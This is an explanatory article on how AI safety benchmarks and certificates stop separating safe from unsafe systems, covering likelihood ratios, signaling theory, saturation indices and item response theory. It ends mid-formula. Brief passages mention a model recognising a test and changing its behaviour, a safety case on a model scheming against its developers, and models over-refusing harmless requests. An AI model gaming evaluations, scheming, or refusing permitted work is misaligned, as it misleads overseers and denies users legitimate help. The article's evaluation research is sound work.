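# How to tell when an AI safety test or certificate no longer separates safe systems from unsafe ones

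## What it means for a safety signal to carry information

A safety signal is a result, published by a developer or an outside examiner, that is meant to show that an AI system is safe to use. Examples include a score on a standard test and a certificate on a company's website. People rely on these signals because they cannot inspect the system themselves, or would not know how to interpret what they found. A signal helps them only if it discriminates, meaning that safe and unsafe systems tend to get different results. A test can stop discriminating with no visible sign of a problem, because the questions stay the same and the scores may even go up.

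### Four kinds of signal

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark that gives a chatbot prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to specialist advice on health or money. A group of language models trained as judges marks each response as a violation or not, and the system receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. The benchmark is intended for companies that build models, companies that put other people's models into products, and the standards bodies and policymakers who write rules for both. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and their benchmark covers only single exchanges, not long conversations. MLCommons (2026), the industry association behind the benchmark, nevertheless plans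 to turn the grades into a consumer-style risk label for AI products. It also plans a service that offers developers both official tests and practice tests for tuning their models.

Developers also evaluate their own models and report the results at release, usually in a document called a system card. Many of these are red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major laboratory now publishes such results before deployment, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main empirical basis for oversight.

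A certificate comes from a third party. The best-known one in AI certifies conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. DQS, a certification body, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), a page from a competing certifier, attributes demand to the expectations of customers, regulators and investors. The auditor examines the organisation's management system, so a company could properly hold the certificate and still sell an unsafe model.

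An attestation is a formal statement by an auditor or the developer that a system or organisation meets stated requirements. It is mainly meant for whoever set those requirements, often a customer or regulator.

### Measuring the information in a result

Medicine has long had to judge how informative a test result is, and its terms also apply to AI safety tests. Suppose that 100 AI systems are on the market and 20 of them are unsafe. The base rate, which is the share of all systems that are unsafe regardless of their test results, is 20%. All 100 take a safety test. At first, 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones pass. Some years later, 99% of the safe systems and 97% of the unsafe ones pass. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

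| | Early: pass | Early: fail | Later: pass | Later: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 safe systems | 76 | 4 | 79.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 unsafe systems | 6 | 14 | 19.4 | 0.6 |
| Share unsafe in the column | 7% | 78% | 20% | 43% |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe systems that fail the test, and specificity is the share of safe systems that pass it. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines both from a two-by-two table like this one, with disease in place of danger. The early test has a sensitivity of 14/20, or 70%, and a specificity of 76/80, or 95%. The later test has a specificity of 99% but a sensitivity of only 3%.

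The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is how much more often safe systems get a given result than unsafe ones:

LR(pass) = P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe) = specificity / (1 − sensitivity)

For the early test this is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. (Medical writers usually put the bad condition on top, as does Kaur, so their ratios are the inverse of this one.) The ratio matters because of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

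odds of being safe after the result = odds before × LR

Before the test, the odds that the system is safe are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. A pass on the early test raises them to about 12.7 to 1, which cuts the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 7%. A pass on the later test has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which lowers that chance only to just under 20%. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives 1 as the value at which a result has no diagnostic worth.

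A likelihood ratio belongs to one result. Mutual information covers the test as a whole: it is the average amount by which the test reduces uncertainty about whether a system is safe. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, builds it up from surprise. An event of probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. Uncertainty, or entropy, is the average surprise still to come:

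H = −Σ p log₂ p

Mutual information is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it:

I(state; result) = H(state) − H(state | result)

With a base rate of 20%, the starting uncertainty is 0.722 bits, and a perfect test would remove all of it. After the early test, 0.378 bits remain for a system that passed and 0.764 for one that failed. The average, weighted by the 82 passes and 18 failures, is 0.447 bits, so the early test provides about 0.27 bits of information, compared with about 0.003 for the later test.

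A yield of 0.27 bits is respectable by medical standards. Benish analyzes a study of 1,057 patients with suspected deep-vein blood clots, where the starting uncertainty was 0.680 bits. A clinical risk score yielded 0.111 bits and a blood test 0.125. Together they yielded 0.197, less than their sum, because they partly duplicated each other. Similar safety tests used together should also yield less than the sum of their separate yields.

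None of this is visible in the average pass rate. In the example, that rate rises from 82% to 98.6% while the number of unsafe systems stays the same, so the rise could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. A lottery that passed 82% of systems at random would match the early test's average but provide no information about which systems are safe. A perfect test would also pass 98.6% of systems if 1.4% were unsafe. Evaluating a test therefore requires comparing the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems. Kaur makes the equivalent point about red-teaming, where testers often report how often their attacks succeed. If a procedure elicits harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, each failure to elicit it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the procedure succeeds against 90% of both, a failure provides no evidence, even though the attack success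 rate on unsafe models is still 90%.

The likelihood ratio defines what we would want to know about a safety signal, but it does not supply the data. The example avoided this problem by stipulating which systems were unsafe. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* observes that if clinicians knew who had the disease, they would not need the test. Doctors can at least often establish the truth later, but for the rarer dangers of AI there may be no such later check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, which held that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with likelihood ratios. They found the exercise useful as a discipline, but did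 not report point estimates in the main text because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

### Which systems, and for what use

The amount of information a test provides depends on how common unsafe systems are. The early test passes 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. If 2 systems in 100 are unsafe instead of 20, the likelihood ratio stays at 3.2, but the information the test provides falls from 0.27 bits to about 0.04, because there is much less uncertainty to remove.

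How informative a test is depends on what it is used for as much as on the population tested. In places where malaria is common, many people carry the parasite, so a blood test may detect infection well and still be a poor guide to whether malaria is causing a particular patient's fever. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* therefore distinguishes detecting infection from diagnosing the illness. Similarly, an AI safety test can be informative about common harms but not rare ones. Kaur considers a model that produces no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts, and asks how far this result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, the result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. The factor falls to 1.3 at one in a thousand and is indistinguishable from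 1 at one in a hundred thousand. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence about everyday misbehaviour but almost no evidence about rare catastrophe. These figures assume roughly independent trials, and a model that recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour would violate that assumption.

A test may also be informative at only one end of its scale. If the leading systems all score near the ceiling (saturation), the scores don't help a buyer choose among them, but they may still help a buyer who wants to exclude the worst products. The exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken under exertion, is a close parallel in medicine. In the data Benish reviews, an extreme reading makes significant coronary disease nearly certain when the prior probability is already high, but a normal reading does little to rule the disease out.

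Reducing a benchmark score to a pass-or-fail label can also discard information. Benish takes a hypothetical test on which healthy and diseased people score one standard deviation apart on average, again with a base rate of 20%. The full score yields 0.106 bits, and the best possible pass mark yields 0.071, about a third less.

### Empty signals and reversed ones

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information. If the ratio is below 1, a system that passes is more likely to be unsafe than one that fails. Suppose there are 80 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, and 60% of the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones pass. Then 27% of the 66 systems that pass are unsafe, compared with 6% of the 34 that fail. This can happen with a voluntary certificate if the worse companies are more eager to get it, a pattern called adverse selection.

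The reversed test in this example yields about 0.05 bits, far more than the nearly uninformative one. Anyone who knows about the reversal can use the test by preferring the systems that failed, but without that knowledge they would be better off with no test. Mutual information measures how strongly results and safety are related but not the direction of the relationship, so an investigator also needs the likelihood ratio.

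Even on an honest test, a harmful output can be evidence for the safer of two hypotheses about a model. In Kaur's 520-prompt case, the rival hypotheses are harmful-output rates of one in a hundred and one in two hundred. A single harmful output favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five on average.

### Separation, pooling and cheap imitation

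Economists' general explanation for why a test stops discriminating starts from the cost of getting a good result. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Weak applicants are worth 1 to the employer and strong ones 2. A quantity y of education costs a weak applicant y and a strong one y/2, and does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y* of education and 1 to the rest. Weak applicants don't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and strong ones do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions, so the employer is right to expect that applicants who meet the requirement are strong and the rest are weak. This is called separation, because the two groups send different signals and the employer can tell them apart.

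In Spence's model, education can separate two groups of workers only if it costs them different amounts. If the cost is the same, both groups invest in it equally and employers can't use it to tell them apart. When both groups send the same signal, which is called pooling, the likelihood ratio is 1.

In an extended version of the example, 20 of 100 applicants are weak, the bar is 1.5, and a new tool lowers the cost of education for the weak from 1 per unit to 0.6. Reaching the bar now costs them 0.9 and brings a raise of 1, so they gain by imitating the strong. As weak applicants join in, the average educated applicant becomes less valuable to the employer, who cuts their wage. Imitation stops being worthwhile once the wage falls to 1.9, when about 9 of the 20 weak applicants hold the credential. Economists call this partial pooling. If the tool lowers the cost to 0.5 per unit, the same as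 for the strong, all 20 join and the wage settles at 1.8. The credential then no longer separates weak applicants from strong ones, but no one has a reason to give it up, because an applicant without it would still look weak. Spence concluded that requirements that convey no information can be stable, so continued demand for a certificate is poor evidence that it works.

Raising the bar can keep the groups separate, but at a higher cost to the strong. With costs of 0.6 and 0.5 per unit, a bar between 1.67 and 2 still separates them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) gets the same result in a fuller model. Easier imitation raises the output that strong applicants need to prove their ability. The extra output can cost more than the AI tools save, in which case total welfare falls even though ability remains fully visible. The model also includes evidence that AI is less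 able to imitate, such as a supervised work trial. More of this evidence can end complete pooling, though partial pooling may remain.

Economists have measured how a signal lost information as language models spread. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, workers used to show their quality by tailoring each application to the job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the site. Before language models, making an application one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, and tailoring predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months before and after the platform launched its own letter-writing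 tool. The workers who had tailored their letters least gained most from the tool, which fits the theory that a signal loses information when the differences in the effort of sending it narrow. The correlation between tailoring and a call from the employer fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to past work on the platform.

How much harm this did is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market with no such signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no actual change in overall hiring or job completion. Both findings can be right, because the simulation removes the signal completely and the observed period after the launch lasted only about five months. Employers could also fall back on another signal, which buyers of AI systems may not have.

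Higher stakes can make a signal uninformative, just as easier imitation can. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models an online market in which sellers either grade their own goods or buy a third party's certificate. A false self-grade damages the seller's reputation, but the damage does not grow with the item's value. Above a certain value, sellers gain more from lying than they lose, and honest sellers can no longer set themselves apart by self-grading. A developer's own safety report may likewise stop being informative as the market for its AI models grows. The certificate still separates good sellers from bad in the paper's model, but only because the model assumes that bad sellers can never obtain one, an assumption that is in doubt for real certificates.

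Some pooling is deliberate. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) argues that certifying every difference in quality is wasteful because people put effort into earning each extra grade, and that the effort saved by grouping a narrow band at the bottom outweighs what is lost. The argument depends on the members of the band being nearly alike, so it does not justify a label that mixes the 20 unsafe systems with the 80 safe ones.

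### Five views of the decisive evidence

The two pass rates in the example are seldom known, so people need other evidence to establish that a signal has failed, and there are five views of what that evidence should be. On the first view, a signal fails when its scores no longer separate the systems that take the test. On the second, it fails when the scores differ because of something other than safety, such as general ability. On the third, it fails when it doesn't predict how systems behave in use. On the fourth, it fails when the procedure that produced it is unsound, even if the score is plausible. On the fifth, the judgement belongs to informed buyers, lenders and insurers with money at stake, and a signal has failed once they stop acting on it.

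## First view: the scores must still separate the systems tested

People who hold the first view judge a test by its resolution, meaning its power to show real differences between the systems tested. Suppose five chatbots score within a point of each other, and a new sample of questions could easily reverse their order. The test then gives a buyer no reason to prefer one to another, whatever its makers meant it to measure. Outsiders can repeat this check whenever a new model appears because it needs only a public table of scores, whereas computing a likelihood ratio requires knowing which systems are unsafe.

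Developers already retire tests for this reason. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that its recent models scored close to perfect on its standard test of requests for banned content, such as hateful material or illicit advice. It called the test "relatively saturated", judged that it no longer gave a useful signal about incremental changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing it. In the later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reported results on a deliberately harder set that resembles difficult conversations from real use.

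### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, quantified this kind of judgement for 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the leading models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated.

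LiveBench is an example of stagnation. Its makers regularly replace its questions to keep them out of training data, but its top five models scored within 1.1 percentage points of each other, at about 79%. A stagnated test can start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slide summary of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* gives the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

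If every leading model refuses 79% of dangerous requests, the test doesn't help in choosing among them, but it does show that they all fail to refuse about a fifth of those requests. If they all refuse 99%, the models may have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, or the test may have become too easy to expose their remaining faults.

### Computing the saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce. It starts from the standard error of a score s, which is roughly how far the score would move if the test's makers had drawn a different sample of items:

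SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

Here n_eff is the effective size of the test. Akhtar and colleagues set it to the square root of the number of items, n^0.5, so a test of 400 items counts as 20. The standard error of the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, combines the two:

SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, R, and the index S follows from R:

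R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. The study labels S values of 0.9 and above very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

Take a test of 400 items on which the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%. The result depends heavily on the effective size:

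| Effective size | SE(gap) | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400^0 = 1 | 0.322 | 0.09 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 400^0.5 = 20 | 0.072 | 0.42 | 0.84 | High |
| 400^1 = 400 | 0.016 | 1.87 | 0.03 | Low |

The same scores can make a benchmark look saturated or fairly healthy, depending on whether its size is taken as the number of items or the square root of that number. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with every item counted the largest would look unsaturated almost automatically. That is a reason for wanting comparable figures, but it doesn't show how noisy any particular test is. Counting a test as smaller than it looks is reasonable, since many items are near-duplicates and scores shift with the wording of prompts, but nothing shows that the square root is the right reduction.

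The choice also matters for the study's own cases. The index for Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, drops from 0.92 to about 0.14 when all 500 items are counted. The index for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, drops from 0.55 to practically zero when all 817 items are counted, because the gap between its first and fifth models is then more than four standard errors. LiveBench's index falls less, from 0.99 to about 0.70.

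Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. When they switched from the square root to the full size, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, the rank correlation was the same and 48.3% stayed in the same category. Most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor basis for a rule that retires a test once S passes 0.7.

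The formula also doesn't account for the highest achievable score. The study uses the best observed score instead, so a cluster of models at 79% counts the same as a cluster at 99%. This is why the study puts LiveBench in the "very high saturation" category while its text describes the result as stagnation. Anyone who uses the index also has to look at the scores.

### What went with saturation, and what did not

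By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count depends on the square root just as the categories do.

When Akhtar and colleagues considered many properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the index is calculated using the number of items. If the test in the example had 6,400 items instead of 400, with the same two scores, S would fall from 0.84 to 0.50 without any change in the models. The advice to use longer tests still holds because they can resolve smaller differences, but the correlation isn't independent evidence for it.

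Several features meant to keep tests from saturating made no clear difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

Developers often keep test questions private so that models cannot train on them. Akhtar and Reuel list the idea that this protects a benchmark as a myth, but their sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. With so few private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed even a large protective effect. It found no evidence that privacy helps, which is weaker than evidence that it doesn't. Their warning to regulators has better support: a rule that names a fixed list of benchmarks can become outdated, because officials often cannot revise the list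 as fast as the benchmarks stop separating systems.

Very little of this evidence comes from safety tests. The 60 tests mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, reading and coding. Only AIR-Bench is plainly a safety benchmark, though TruthfulQA also counts if truthfulness is part of safety. Researchers can compute the index for any safety test with accuracy-like scores, but 29 in 60 is not the share of safety tests that have saturated.

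More direct evidence comes from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard maintained at Stanford University. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' results on the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only the fourth, HarmBench, left much room for models to differ, with an average pass rate of 67%.

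Such a test may still serve as a coarse filter, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also accepts. The right comparison therefore depends on who is using the test. The saturation index covers only the top five models, which suits a buyer choosing among the leaders. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) instead compared the top model with the median one, and excluded four benchmarks because the normalised gap was under 0.05.

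### From total scores to single items

Total scores only partly show how well a test separates two models, because the separation also depends on how many failures the models share. In the 400-item example, the better model fails 16 items and scores 96%, while the other fails 28 and scores 93%. The index treats these as results from two separate tests, although both models answered the same questions. If the other model also fails all 16 items that the better model fails, their results differ on 12 items, and the better model passes all 12. A split this uneven would happen by luck only about once in 2,000 times if the models were evenly matched. If they share just one failure, their results differ on 42 items and the better model passes 27 of them. Luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

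*PRISM-VLM* (2026), which presents a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, uses a comparison of this kind. It redraws the test's items at random 2,000 times, recomputes the difference between each pair of models each time, and counts the pair as separated if the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero. The paper's own combined score separated 97.0% of the 861 pairs among 42 models, while individual earlier benchmarks separated 44% to 80%. The share of pairs separated is easier to interpret than the saturation index, but computing it requires every model's result on every item, which developers often don't publish.

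Results for single items also show which questions separate the systems tested. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts the pairs of models separated by each item on a 406-item test about Indian financial regulation. An item separates two models if one answers it correctly and the other doesn't, so an item that k of the 12 models pass separates k × (12 − k) pairs. An item that six models pass separates 36 of the 66 pairs, and one that 11 pass separates 11. All 12 models passed 143 items and all 12 failed another five, so 36.5% of the items separated no models. One group of 134 items, a third of the test, accounted for 69% of all the separation.

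### Item response theory

Counting treats every split as equally meaningful, though on some items it is the weaker models that pass. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, has a standard method that takes this into account, called item response theory. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance rises around that point. On a safety test, "ability" means only a tendency to give the response that counts as a pass. Software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the full table of passes and failures.

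The information that an item gives about a system of ability θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

This is Fisher information, which measures how precisely we can estimate θ from the answers. It is different from mutual information, which is measured in bits and describes how much a test reveals about safety. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the Fisher information summed over all the items.

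If an item has a discrimination of 1 and a system has an even chance of passing it, the item's information is 0.25. If the chance is 99%, the information is 0.0099, so it takes about 25 of these easy items to match one that the system has an even chance of passing. The formula squares discrimination, so an item with a discrimination of 2 and an even chance of a pass provides as much information as about a hundred of the easy items.

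An item that every model passes doesn't help to compare them, because it adds one point to every raw score and leaves the gaps unchanged. In the fitted statistical model, the item's difficulty tends towards minus infinity, so P approaches 1 and P(1 − P) approaches zero. If every model handles 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts safely, the benchmark separates the models no better than the other 100 prompts would alone.

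The formula is also useful for choosing the items in a safety test. An item gives the most information about systems whose ability matches its difficulty, so a certifier with a single pass mark should choose items whose difficulty is close to that mark.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks. They collected one answer per item from up to 192 language models, from small open models to commercial ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and marked the answers with each benchmark's own scoring method. They then fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately.

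The eight benchmarks had 5,255 items. The researchers removed those without usable answers and those on which all the models got the same result, which left 5,067. They lost less than 4% of the items, whereas 36.5% of the items in the financial test separated no models. One reason is probably that the group was large and varied. Among 192 models, at least one is likely to fail almost any item, and one different result is enough to keep the item in. Yet an item that 191 of 192 models pass separates only about 1% of the pairs. A low share of items with identical results across a large, mixed group is therefore weak evidence that a test can separate the few models a buyer is considering.

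Among the remaining items, discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Likelihood-ratio tests showed that a version of the statistical model with equal discrimination for all items fitted worse on all eight. This variation makes short tests possible. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the AI model's earlier answers, produced rankings that correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94.

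Estimates of discrimination can be unreliable with so few test-takers; human exams usually have thousands. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, and re-estimated those items' discrimination on the other half. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Statistical constraints that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Without such constraints, anyone who uses a few dozen models to prune a safety test down to its "best" items will mostly pick items that looked discriminating by chance.

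The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between scores. They applied it to the estimated abilities, on each benchmark, of the 134 models with complete data. If safety were one trait, a single factor should have been enough, but one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the three-factor version, though they regard only the finding of "at least two" factors as robust.

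| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

Five of these benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench) nominally test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. The factors' names are also open to question. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by searching the answer for set phrases, so what they have in common may be partly the scoring method. The researchers describe the names as summaries of a statistical pattern, not as validated traits.

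The clearest pattern is that models scoring well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. A general readiness to refuse seems to explain much of what makes a model look safe on the first two tests.

A developer who publishes one overall safety score may hide differences that the separate tests still show. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 60% and answers 90%. Each test separates the two by 30 points, but both models average 75%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their data. A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was hard to reproduce from 25 well-chosen items, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when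 they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that stricter models scored higher on all three. The reversed average is a cleaner measurement but hardly a better definition of safety, because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests.

### Differences near the ceiling

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the same two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, four of them with HELM Safety results for 77 or more models. They measured how much discrimination varies between items by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was lowest on SimpleSafetyTests (0.46), where items contribute fairly evenly, followed by HarmBench (0.61) and Anthropic Red Team (0.69). It was highest on AIR-Bench (0.92), SafetyBench (0.93) and the biology part of WMDP (0.97), where a small minority of items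 provides much of the signal.

A test's length is therefore a poor guide to how finely it separates systems. AIR-Bench has 5,694 items, but six chosen adaptively ranked ten held-out models almost as the full test did, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With 38 items, random selection did nearly as well as adaptive selection. However, these models varied widely in quality, and ranking such a mixed group is much easier than ranking five leading models.

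Of 77 models tested on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people, 67 scored above 95%. Yet the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, on a scale where one unit is the standard deviation assumed for models in general. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that item response theory can separate models that raw scores cannot.

That is only partly right. A model at 95.7% fails 43 prompts and one at 99.9% fails a single prompt, a difference of more than six standard errors when all 1,000 items count, so the raw scores had already separated them. The fitted abilities also put the models in nearly the same order as the raw scores on every benchmark (a rank correlation of at least 0.97). The method mainly spreads out the scores at the top of the scale, where the estimates are least certain. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the ability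 estimate for a model that fails one prompt in 1,000 has a standard error of about 1 unit, compared with roughly 0.16 for the model that fails 43. The models at the two ends of the range do differ, but the order of models with similar scores near the top may not mean much.

A pass rate above 95% does not by itself show that a test can no longer separate the systems tested. On a safety test, failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1% could mean that one product misbehaves daily and the other seldom does.

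Spagliardi and colleagues add that an item's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models tested. All of next year's models may pass an item that sharply divides this year's. A safety test's maintainers therefore have to re-estimate these values as the market changes, and a good discrimination result from two years ago is no evidence that the test still separates systems.

### What the systems are separated by

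None of these calculations uses information about which systems are safe. Ranking models by the number of letters in their names would separate most of them with no measurement error, and would give excellent values on every measure in this section.

A large enough test can also separate systems by differences too small to matter. On 100,000 items, scores of 96.0% and 95.5% are more than five standard errors apart when every item counts. That difference is statistically decisive, but a buyer might reasonably ignore it. Similarly, in the example of 100 AI systems, where the later test has pass rates of 99% and 97%, a large enough sample would establish the difference beyond doubt without making a pass any more informative.

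Refusal rates can separate models in a misleading way. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on biology research prompts at several levels of risk. Some models refused far more often than others, so the refusal rate separated them clearly. But a model can refuse often without refusing the right requests. The study also measured how well refusals tracked the danger of the request, and ranking the models by this measure instead could reverse their order.

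HarmBench has a similar problem. On the first view, it is the only refusal dataset in HELM Safety worth keeping, because its scores still separate the models. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single trait could explain the differences in scores. They fitted statistical models with one or more traits and used them to predict results held back from the fitting. Separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted those results better than any single trait did. About a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text. As the researchers point out, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, so some of the differences in HarmBench scores have little to do with willingness to refuse dangerous requests.

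## Second view: the scores must differ because of safety, not something else

People who hold the second view think a test's scores should differ because the systems differ in safety. A general-knowledge exam would rank 50 chatbots reliably, but a buyer who mistook it for a safety test would learn only which chatbots know the most. The mistake is easy to make because larger and newer models do better on most tests, including many labeled as safety tests.

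A general-knowledge exam lacks construct validity as a safety test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

### Two checks on what a test measures

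Psychologists check construct validity by comparing tests with one another. Results should be similar for tests of the same property (convergent validity) and less similar for tests of different properties (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity concerns the difference between properties, not between safe and unsafe systems. If two benchmarks both measure honesty, they should rank a set of models in much the same order, and neither order should closely match the results of a mathematics exam. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who set out this approach in 1959, also warned that tests can produce similar results just because they share a method. For example, two multiple-choice tests may rank models alike because some models are better at answering multiple-choice questions.

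*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied these checks to 53 models. It grouped 56 benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, dropped eight with unreliable rankings, and compared the rest by rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models alike. Among tests of refusal, of bias and of detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests that shared their label.

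Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, can differ because of reasoning ability rather than bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with an average difference in correlation strength of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). It is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

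The study also supported the warning about shared methods. A shared answer format predicted similarity between two benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When the researchers divided the tests only into those graded by a language model and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted greater similarity.

Two tests can also agree weakly when neither is faulty. "Bias" may cover several unrelated faults, just as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed at least two traits to explain eight safety benchmarks. The Apgar score for newborns adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together, and doctors don't consider it faulty for that reason. A failed convergence check is therefore a reason to read the test items, as with BBQ, but it doesn't by itself show that either test is faulty.

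### The charge of safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the worry about capability into a measurement. Their title is a name for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every test on the same scale. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differed most:

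capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

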